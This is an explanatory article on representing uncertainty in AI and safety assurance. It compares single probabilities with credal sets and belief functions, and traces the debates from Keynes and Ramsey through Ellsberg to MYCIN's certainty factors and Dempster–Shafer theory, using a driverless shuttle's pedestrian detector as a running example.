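# Representing uncertainty in AI systems: single probabilities, sets of probabilities and their use in safety assurance

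## What it means to represent uncertainty, and what a safety argument needs from it

Driverless vehicles, diagnostic software and other automated systems nearly always act on incomplete information. Representing uncertainty means writing down what such a system, or the people responsible for it, do not know, in a form that supports calculation and decisions. The usual form is a single probability for each event. Since the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and engineers have proposed alternatives, including ranges of probabilities, sets of probabilities, and measures that break some of the rules of probability. The choice matters in practice when someone must approve a machine before it is used where it could hurt people.

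A driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town after dark might use a neural network to detect from camera images whether a person is in the road. Engineers could test the network on ten night scenes, each with a pedestrian in view, and find that it is right in nine. Or they could test it on 1,000 such scenes and find that it is right in 900. The success rate is 90% in both cases, but the larger test provides more evidence.

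The shuttle also raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Its software has to decide, many times a second, whether a person is in the road right now. Before the shuttle gets a licence, an inspector has to decide how good the detector is.

### Variation in the world and lack of knowledge

An engineer who knew for certain that the detector finds 90% of pedestrians still could not say whether it will find the next one, because night scenes differ in rain, glare and the colour of people's coats. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from variation in the world and would remain even if the right model were known. Not knowing whether the true rate is 90% or 70% is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More evidence could reduce it, so a lot remains after ten scenes and much less after 1,000. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist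 in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the two words to the Latin *alea*, for the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing a coin toss with an unfamiliar word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the toss. They can remove their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary, but that won't help them predict how the coin will land.

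The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. If the engineers add a thermal camera, some scenes that looked ambiguous become easy, so part of what counted as irreducible noise was missing information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with two overlapping classes of data that separate once the learner uses a second feature. But a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty comes down.

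Whether more evidence reduces uncertainty depends on the kind of evidence, so a large number of tests gives little assurance if the tests are all alike. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet survives any quantity of data of the kind the system meets in use. In the proof, the answer depends on a hidden yes-or-no fact that the ordinary data carry no information about, but that a single observation obtained by other means reveals. Something similar happens with the shuttle if nobody in a wheelchair ever crosses the test route. The engineers would learn nothing about how well the detector finds wheelchair users from another 10,000 nights on that route, but they might learn a good deal from an afternoon of tests with wheelchair users on a closed track.

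Researchers disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is greatest. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a learner whose belief is split between two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the models not yet ruled out, but near its minimum if it means the number of those models, since only two remain.

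### One probability, or a set of them

A precise probability is a single number between 0 and 1 for each event. A certain event gets 1, and the probabilities of events that cannot occur together add up. New evidence changes the numbers through Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B)

*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) gives the more convenient form of Bayes' rule for two competing hypotheses: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Suppose a person is in the shuttle's path in 2% of night scenes, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. The detector raises an alarm in 90% of scenes with a person and in 5% of empty ones, so an alarm is 18 times as likely with a person there as without. The odds after an alarm are then 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%.

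The 90% in that calculation came from the test, and the calculation is the same whether the test had ten scenes or 1,000. A Bayesian can do better by treating the detection rate as unknown too. If every rate between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely, then after s successes in n trials the probability of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 83% after nine successes in ten trials and 90% after 900 in 1,000. One more miss would lower the first figure to 77%, but would lower the second by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Defenders of precise probability argue that this stability, or resilience, shows how much evidence supports a number.

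The final probability does not show how much is known, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, where every bias is treated as equally likely. Averaging over the possible biases gives a probability of 1/2 for heads in both cases. They grant the common Bayesian reply that the difference may not matter to an agent that must decide immediately. It does matter when the agent can refuse to decide, wait or gather more information. The shuttle can slow down until it has a better view, and the inspector can ask for another 500 scenes.

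A credal set can represent this difference. It is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, all treated as compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. The fair coin gets the single value 1/2, while the unknown coin can get the whole range from 0 to 1, which is called vacuous because it rules nothing out.

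Suppose nobody has counted pedestrians on the shuttle's road, and the engineers can defend only the statement that a person is in its path in somewhere between 1% and 5% of scenes. When the alarm sounds, each committee member applies Bayes' rule separately. The member who started at 1% arrives at about 15% and the member who started at 5% arrives at about 49%, so those are the new lower and upper probabilities. The corresponding figures for an empty road follow at once, because the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation:

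upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A)

So the lower probability of an empty road is 51% and the upper probability is 85%. In this example, the range comes from the starting set. To get a range from nine successes in ten trials, we also need a rule for which starting opinions to include.

### What an assurance case contains

In many safety-critical industries, the developer has to give the inspector an assurance case, often called a safety case, rather than a bare probability. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Makers of driverless vehicles will soon have to provide one too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear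 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must do so through a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

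For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the town route at night. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the detector finds pedestrians early enough and that the brakes then stop the vehicle in time. The narrowest claims are supported by evidence, which here would include the record of the 1,000 night scenes. Many of the steps connecting one level to the next hold only on some condition, such as that the test scenes resemble the actual route. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, ask people writing a safety argument to state these conditions separately as "sideclaims", because the remaining doubt is so often about them.

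A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, if all 1,000 scenes were filmed in dry weather, that fact is a defeater for the step from the test record to the claim about the route. The developer can answer it with new evidence from wet nights, narrow the claim to dry nights, or argue that rain makes no difference. The last answer needs particular scrutiny because it dismisses the defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording a rationale for every defeater, the assumptions behind it and an estimate of its severity. It describes this record as most important when someone dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then audit the reasoning.

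Uncertainty enters a safety case in two places. The first is inside a claim, such as "the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian less than once in 10,000 demands". This claim is about the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. Software engineers once objected that a program fails systematically, every time the same circumstances recur, so it was meaningless to talk about its reliability. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, reply that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise, and that the probability describes this uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that always gives the same output for the same image.

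The rest is uncertainty about the claim, as in "we are 95% confident of that". Confidence here means an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true. The assessor may have doubts because the evidence may be thin, a step in the argument may be invalid, or the setting may differ from the one the developers had in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby call an assessment of uncertainty within the claim internal and an assessment of uncertainty about the claim external. They suggest that a case could treat aleatoric uncertainty internally and epistemic uncertainty externally.

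Confusing the two can be expensive, as a short calculation from Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright shows. Let an assessor hold with confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is below y, and be willing to say nothing else. In the worst case the true figure sits right at y if the claim holds, and the system fails every single time if it does not. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

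(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

With 95% confidence in one failure per 10,000 demands, this comes to about 0.05, or one failure in 20. Almost all of that comes from the 5% doubt about the claim. To guarantee one in 1,000 this way, starting from a claim of one in 10,000, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. The worst case is deliberately harsh, since a week of riding the shuttle would show that it does not fail every time, and there are less pessimistic ways to calculate confidence. But under any method, the assessor must take into account the 95% confidence as well as the claimed failure rate.

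### Four tests for a representation

*Uncertainty measures* (2021) divides a theory of uncertainty into two parts: a mathematical object that encodes an uncertain state of the world, and an operator for reasoning with it. Either part can be flawed. Walley judged the theories of the 1990s by six criteria: a clear interpretation, room for imprecision, justified rules of calculation, consistency, inputs that people can realistically supply, and feasible computation. Four tests cover the main needs of a safety argument, including a comparison with what actually happens, which Walley's criteria lack.

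The representation should be able to express "we do not know". One way to measure how much is unknown is to add the lower probabilities of an event and its negation, then subtract the sum from 1. After the shuttle's alarm the result is about 0.33. For a precise probability it is always zero, however little evidence there is. Precise probabilists answer that 0.5 is already the noncommittal value for a coin, but this works less well for the inspector, who cannot tell a 0.5 based on long experience from one based on none. A wide range is also ambiguous, since it can result as easily from two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other as from having no witnesses.

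A representation of uncertainty also has to remain sound when engineers update it or combine it with others. If the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a thermal sensor also misses 10%, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both miss. That figure is correct only if the misses are independent, and heavy rain may blind both sensors at once. An engineer who doesn't know how the misses are related can say only that the chance is between 0 and 10%. A rule that returns 1% without stating that it assumes independence gives a more precise answer than the evidence supports.

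If hitting someone is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the shuttle should brake whenever the probability of a person ahead exceeds 1%. Every probability in the credal set is above that threshold after the alarm, since the lowest is 15%. An emergency stop that could throw standing passengers to the floor might call for a threshold of 30%. With a single probability of 27%, the shuttle should not make that stop. A range from 15% to 49% includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, so the shuttle needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the set or slowing down to look again, and the safety argument must justify that rule.

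A representation of uncertainty should be open to being proved wrong by outcomes. For single probabilities, the usual check is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the scenes to which the detector gives a 27% chance of a person, about 27% should contain one. For predicted sets, the check is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. High coverage is not enough, because a set that lists every possible answer always contains the true one but is useless. Average coverage can also be misleading, since sets that contain the true answer in 95% of scenes over day and night together may do much worse at night, when this shuttle runs. The inspector's own 95% is the hardest number to check, because it concerns a single design and the failures that would count against it are supposed to be rare.

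## One number or a range: the arguments of 1921–1967

An inspector who reports 95% confidence assumes that a degree of belief has a numerical value. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes denied that it always does. He treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and thought that people could measure it only in special cases, such as games of chance. In other cases they could at best say which of two conclusions was more probable, and sometimes not even that. Keynes argued that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, the probability of rain may be neither greater than, less than, nor equal to the probability of no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* reproduces a diagram from his *Treatise on Probability* in which several paths run from impossibility to certainty. Two probabilities are comparable only if one path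 passes through both. Representing belief with a set of probabilities produces the same kind of incomparability, though it is unclear whether Keynes would have accepted such a set as a model of his view.

Keynes described a second quantity, the weight of an argument. In the chapter reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, he explains that new relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to its weight. In his terms, the larger test of the shuttle's detector carries more weight than the smaller one. Weight also differs from the spread of a distribution. If evidence shows that a quantity thought to lie anywhere from 5 to 9 must be 5, 8 or 9, we know more, yet the spread around the best estimate may have grown. Keynes was unsure how much practical use the idea had, since he could find no principle for when to stop collecting evidence, but he returned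 to it in his *General Theory* of 1936. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote there in which he separates "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers readers to the earlier chapter.

The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, also published in 1921. He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for either method. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can count the breakage as an ordinary cost, but someone starting an unfamiliar business has no records from which to estimate the chance of failure.

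### The Dutch book and its premise

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey thought Keynes had looked for numbers in the wrong place. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, wrote that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and suspected that nobody else could, because people agreed so little about them. He proposed to measure a belief by the gambles a person would accept. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving α for certain and a gamble that yields β if a statement is true and γ if it is false. Then

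degree of belief = (α − γ) / (β − γ)

In Ramsey's account, a person believes in rain to degree 0.6 if they are indifferent between 60 for certain and a gamble worth 100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Ramsey measured these amounts by their value to the person because he did not think expected money was a proper guide to conduct. He did not expect great accuracy, and compared working out his system in full detail to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two.

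Ramsey showed that consistent beliefs measured this way obey the laws of probability. Anyone whose beliefs broke those laws, he wrote, "could have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would lose whatever happened. Philosophers now call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based his own theory of probability on avoiding such losses, a requirement he called coherence.

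A bet on rain pays 1 if it rains, and a bet against rain pays 1 if it does not. Someone who buys both bets for 0.60 each spends 1.20, receives 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If this person instead values each bet at 0.40, an opponent can buy both from them for 0.80 and collect 1. The person avoids both losses only if the two prices add up to exactly 1.

The addition rule follows in the same way. Suppose someone prices bets on two events that cannot both happen at 0.30 each, and a bet that either happens at 0.70. An opponent sells them the combined bet for 0.70 and buys the two separate bets for 0.60 in total. The payouts cancel, so the person loses 0.10.

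The first trap requires only that the person be willing to buy, while the other two also require them to sell at the price they would pay. De Finetti's theory includes this second requirement, although avoiding a sure loss does not by itself demand it. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) describes the theory as requiring the person to name one price and be ready to take either side of the bet.

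The statistician Cedric Smith dropped the requirement in 1961. He still tested beliefs by betting odds, but he allowed the resulting probabilities to lie within intervals. Someone might buy the bet on rain at 0.40 or less, sell it at 0.70 or more, and decline to trade in between. These two prices are the lower and upper probabilities of the previous section. An opponent who sells the bet at 0.40 and buys it back at 0.70 loses 0.30 to this person. The opponent also loses by selling them bets both on and against rain. Buying a bet against rain for 0.30 has the same results as selling a bet on rain for 0.70, so the person would pay at most 0.40 for one bet and 0.30 for the other, and would receive 1. No combination of these trades can guarantee the person a loss, because someone with the single probability 0.55 would consider every one of them favourable, and a collection of trades with a positive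 expected gain cannot lose in every case.

In 1962, de Finetti and the American statistician Savage, who became the leading advocate of personal probability, answered Smith with an example that Vicig and Seidenfeld retell in euros. A vendor offers 100 tickets, priced from 1 to 100 euros, that each pay 100 euros if an event happens, and another 100 at the same prices that each pay 100 euros if it does not. Someone with the single probability 0.63 buys 63 tickets of the first kind and 37 of the second, and gains 3,581 euros if the event happens and 981 if it does not. Someone with the interval from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only the tickets that are worth their price at every probability in the interval, 53 of the first kind and 27 of the second, and gains 3,491 or 891 euros. Using the interval leaves them 90 euros worse off whether or not the event happens.

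The example assumes that the second buyer considers each ticket separately. The 20 tickets they passed over cost 910 euros together and are certain to pay 1,000, so the buyer can see that they are a bargain without a precise probability. Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that a person with an interval should compare whole combinations of tickets and reject any combination that another one beats in every case. The example therefore shows that the rule for a single bet can't be applied to each bet separately in a larger decision, but it doesn't refute the use of intervals.

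De Finetti had another objection, which does not depend on the choice of rule. If we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can calculate limits for its area, but the triangle itself has a definite area. In the same way, he thought, an interval describes what an observer has not yet learned about a person's opinion, or what the person has not yet thought through.

### Cox's theorem and the real-number assumption

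In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for single probabilities without mentioning bets. He asked how a measure of plausibility must behave if it is to agree with ordinary logic, and began from these assumptions:

- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B.

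Call the function in the last assumption F. Logic makes no distinction between "(A and B) and C" and "A and (B and C)", so both ways of calculating the plausibility must agree:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

With some further conditions on smoothness, every solution is ordinary multiplication on a changed scale. After a suitable rescaling, the plausibilities of A and "not A" also add to 1. Cox concluded that any acceptable measure of plausibility can be rescaled into a probability.

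The proof requires the equation to hold for all values of x, y and z, but a problem with finitely many possibilities gives only finitely many values. Halpern used this fact to build a counterexample in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999). According to *The Cox Theorem*, he combined two slightly different probability distributions on a set of 12 elements. The result satisfies Cox's assumptions, but no function F that fits it can satisfy the equation everywhere. Since artificial intelligence deals mostly with finite problems, Halpern advised taking arguments based on Cox "with a grain of salt".

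Defenders have repaired the theorem by adding assumptions. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) objects that Halpern allows a different plausibility function for each problem, and requires one function for all problems, however complex. *The Cox Theorem* excludes the counterexample by requiring that plausibilities keep their meaning when the numerical scale changes. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, acknowledges that Cox had seen the need to assume the equation for all values, and adds that the theorem then excludes any notion of belief with finitely many grades. None of these repairs justifies the first assumption. Smith's bettor needs two numbers for rain, 0.4 and 0.7, so the theorem does not apply to that person.

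### Savage's axioms and Ellsberg's urn

Savage's 1954 argument starts from preferences between acts. One of his axioms requires a person to rank all acts consistently. Smith explained why in the discussion printed as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962): someone who preferred strawberries and cream to bread and butter, bread and butter to stale cheese, and stale cheese to strawberries and cream could never choose among the three. Under another axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same result in some circumstance, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy these axioms and a few more technical conditions must act as if maximising expected utility with one precise probability for each event.

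Smith told the meeting that he saw "no loophole of escape". He later wrote in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (1977) that his 1961 paper had relaxed Savage's assumptions without greatly affecting the results. The weak point in those assumptions is the demand for a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that being undecided between two options differs from being indifferent, and that a small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. If one of two jobs paid an extra £10 a year, someone who had been indifferent between them would choose it, but someone who had been undecided may remain so.

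Others at the meeting doubted that they could supply the numbers. Egon Pearson, one of the founders of the standard theory of statistical tests, could not imagine assigning prior probabilities that would satisfy him in many real problems. Savage answered that "the difficulty of a choice does not make it escapable". He argued that any decision a statistician makes implies a rate of exchange between one kind of error and another, and that it is often enough to know that rate to within a factor of 5, 10 or even 100. The statistician D. R. Cox (not the Cox of the theorem) raised a problem that rough numbers do not solve. Giving an unknown quantity a probability distribution over an interval implies that it probably lies outside any particular small part of that interval, which is more than someone claims by saying only that it could be anywhere in the interval.

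*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) presented this difference as a choice between bets. Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

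| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | black | between 0 and 60 |
| III | red or yellow | between 30 and 90 |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, because they know the chance of red, and IV to III, because they know that 60 balls win. If they were maximising expected utility with probabilities r, b and y, the first preference would require r > b. The second would require b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay 0 on yellow, and changing that shared payoff to 1 turns them into III and IV, so under the principle anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

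A set of probabilities can accommodate these choices. Red has probability 1/3, while black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff compares 1/3 with 0 in the first pair and 1/3 with 2/3 in the second, so picks I and IV. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that this works only if the set is the person's final state of opinion. On de Finetti's view, the interval stands in for a single number still to be settled. A person who chooses I over II has then settled on a probability for black below 1/3, which puts yellow above 1/3 and makes III better than IV.

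Precise Bayesians can reply that the choices are a mistake, which people should correct once they see the contradiction. In support, they can point out that someone free to bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to decide, which makes the chance of winning exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg answered that the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" and that people followed a rule, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied. How common the pattern is can't settle whether it is rational. Experiments have found it in many subjects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, though some suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually suppose.

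The other reply is that people suspect a trick. Someone might believe, with probability 1/5, that the organiser has filled the urn to spoil whichever bet they take, and otherwise consider black and yellow equally likely. For this person, bet II wins with probability 4/15, less than the 1/3 for bet I, and bet III wins with probability 3/5, less than the 2/3 for bet IV. They therefore make Ellsberg's choices even though their beliefs are precise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein gave an explanation of this kind in 2009, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, had already shown that suspicion can also produce Smith's two prices. In his model, people with precise beliefs set a lower price for buying than for selling because the other party may know something they don't.

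Morris grants that people might avoid unknown odds even when nobody could exploit their ignorance, but doubts that such cases matter much in economics. They matter more in engineering, since the weather on a shuttle's route does not depend on what an inspector decides. But the developer who supplies the test results may well know more than the inspector, so some suspicion is reasonable in engineering too.

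### Good's and Dempster's ranges

The British statistician I. J. Good took a position between de Finetti's and Smith's. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his picture of the mind as a black box that outputs comparisons, such as "X is more likely than Y", but not the numbers behind them. If someone thinks rain is more likely than two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, but less likely than heads in one toss, they have placed its probability between 1/4 and 1/2. More comparisons narrow the range. Interpreters disagree about whether Good believed that a precise probability existed inside the box or used it only as an aid to calculation.

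In 1967 the American statistician Arthur Dempster derived ranges from sources of information whose outcomes have known probabilities but may each be compatible with several answers. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the source yields "red" with probability 1/3 and "not red" with probability 2/3, and "not red" is compatible with both black and yellow. The lower probability of an answer is the total probability of the outcomes that guarantee it, and the upper probability is the total probability of those that allow it. Black therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while "black or yellow" has 2/3 for both. Dempster also gave a rule for combining independent sources, which later became central to a theory of evidence for expert systems.

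Savage eventually made a guarded mention of such ideas in a footnote added to the 1972 edition of his book. He called a set of probability measures, especially a convex one, a "tempting representation of the unsure" (quoted in Vicig and Seidenfeld), and cited Smith, Good and Dempster.

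## Rival ways of handling uncertainty in expert systems, 1975–1995

Savage and his critics argued about what an ideally consistent person would believe. In the 1970s engineers faced a practical version of this question when they tried to put specialists' knowledge into software known as expert systems. The best-known early example was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built at Stanford University to diagnose blood infections and meningitis and recommend drugs for them. It stored medical knowledge as several hundred if–then rules. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN group recalls that the doctors who supplied the rules kept saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The programmers therefore needed numbers to represent how strongly a finding supported a conclusion.

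Builders of expert systems started with probabilities and gave them up. To apply Bayes' rule to a disease, a program needs to know how often each combination of findings occurs in people who have it. Ten yes-or-no findings make 1,024 combinations, so the program needs 1,023 numbers for every disease. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a 1976 critique of MYCIN, names the shortage of data for such estimates as the main practical difficulty. Earlier medical programs had used a shortcut called simple Bayes, which assumes that findings are independent among patients with the same disease, so that ten numbers per disease are enough. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani report in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that several of these programs were more accurate than experienced physicians. But the programs covered small areas of medicine, and one research group found that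 accuracy fell as a program took in more findings, because more of them violated the independence assumption.

### Certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan replaced probabilities with certainty factors. A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that states how far a finding should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. When two rules with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

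X + Y × (1 − X)

Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second finding removes half of the doubt left by the first, and the order of the findings makes no difference. An expert has to supply only one number per rule.

MYCIN originally handled contrary evidence more crudely. It combined the evidence on each side separately, then subtracted the disbelief from the belief. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring belief to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then leave 0.199. The program treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones. From about 1977 the group divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, which turns 0.199 into more than 0.99.

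Much of this arithmetic turned out to be ordinary probability. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), David Heckerman showed that the official definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the combining rules, and that the rules make sense if each factor is a rescaled likelihood ratio. (He presented this at the first of a series of workshops on uncertainty in AI. Many of the later workshop papers carry the date 2013, when they went online.) For positive factors, one rescaling that works is

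certainty factor = (likelihood ratio − 1) / likelihood ratio

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of independent findings, which gives 5, and this converts back to a factor of (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. MYCIN's rule therefore relied on the kind of independence assumption that had made people distrust simple Bayes. Heckerman and colleagues point out that it needed an even stronger one. The findings must also be independent among all patients without the disease, which is unlikely when those patients have several different diseases.

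Under the original definition, a certainty factor measures the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes. Adams had noticed that a program that ranks diseases by this factor can put a less probable disease first. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, the first gets a factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75. Adams also showed that experts can't choose the factors freely. If a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and one finding supports it with strength 0.7, then under his independence assumptions any other supporting finding must have a strength of less than about 0.04.

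MYCIN performed well anyway, partly because its chains of reasoning were short. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with all the factors rounded. When they rounded each factor's magnitude to 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, since one drug works against many organisms. The program's success is weak evidence for certainty factors, because much rougher numbers would have led to most of the same prescriptions.

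MYCIN's certainty factors also combined different quantities. Its builders gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* so that the program would not overlook it, because the bacterium often kills burn patients. That danger is a reason to treat a possible infection, but it is not evidence that the patient has one. A factor of 0.2 could mean either that an expert was sure of a small effect or that the expert was only 20% sure of any connection. MYCIN had no way to record what Keynes had called the weight of the evidence.

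### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

In 1976 the American statistician Glenn Shafer turned Dempster's ranges into a general theory of evidence that separates support from ignorance. The MYCIN group took some years to see its relevance. Gordon and Shortliffe call it "particularly appealing" in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, but the group never built it into MYCIN.

Suppose the shuttle's sensors pick up an object that must be a person, a dog or a bin. A probability distribution divides a total weight of 1 among these three possibilities. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a mass function m divides it among *sets* of possibilities. Mass on a set supports the set as a whole without favouring any member. The masses add up to 1 and the empty set gets none. If a thermal camera shows that the object is warm, the engineers might put 0.6 on {person, dog} and the other 0.4 on the full set of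 three, to represent what they don't know.

Each event A then gets two numbers, a belief and a plausibility:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

A bin has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4, since only the uncommitted mass is compatible with a bin. A person has belief 0 and plausibility 1. An event's plausibility always equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite event, as with upper and lower probabilities.

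Now an ordinary camera shows that the object is upright, and the engineers put 0.5 on {person, bin} and 0.5 on the full set. Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying every mass from one source with every mass from the other and giving each product to the overlap of the two sets:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K)

K = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C that do not overlap

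| | Camera: {person, bin}, 0.5 | Camera: full set, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal: {person, dog}, 0.6 | {person}, 0.30 | {person, dog}, 0.30 |
| Thermal: full set, 0.4 | {person, bin}, 0.20 | full set, 0.20 |

Every pair overlaps, so K is 0 and no correction is needed. The belief in a person is 0.30, although neither sensor singled out a person. If the sensors had assigned their 0.6 and 0.5 directly to "person", the belief would have been 0.8, as in MYCIN.

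When sources contradict each other, some of the products fall on pairs with no overlap. Dempster's rule discards these products, whose sum is K, and divides the rest by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, criticised this step in 1979 with an example about two doctors. One doctor thinks a patient has meningitis with probability 99% and a brain tumour with probability 1%. The other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain even though both doctors consider it very unlikely.

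One answer, already in Shafer's theory, is to discount sources that may be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that a doctor's opinion is worthless, we multiply that doctor's masses by 0.9 and put the other 10% on the full set. Doing this for both doctors gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour 1%, with 5% uncommitted.

Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflicting mass to the full set, which leaves almost total ignorance about this patient. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assumed that at least one of the doctors is right and moved each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, so 98% of the mass goes to "meningitis or concussion".

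Defenders could also point out that Bayes' rule makes the tumour certain too, if we start with equal probabilities and treat the doctors' numbers as independent evidence. This happens because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had allowed 0.1% for it, the tumour would come out at about 5%. So Zadeh's example is as much a warning about zero probabilities as about Dempster's rule. Still, K = 0.9999 is a sign that something is badly wrong with the inputs, and dividing by 1 − K removes that sign from the answer. A safety argument that uses the rule should therefore report K as well.

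Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a different objection, which he illustrated with an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, A, B or C, chosen by lot, will go free. A guard who knows the result truthfully tells A that B will not be freed. If C is going free, the guard had to name B. If A is going free, the guard could have named B or C, and we don't know how he would choose. Let q be the chance that he would name B in that case. By Bayes' rule, A's chance of freedom is now q/(1 + q), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives the maximum, 1/2. It would also give 1/2 if the guard had named C, so A's chance rises from 1/3 whichever prisoner the guard names.

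Shafer replied to such critics that a belief function measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, and that they were wrong to treat it as a range around an unknown probability. This reply avoids the contradiction but gives engineers no obvious way to use the numbers in a decision about braking.

### Possibility measures and fuzzy sets

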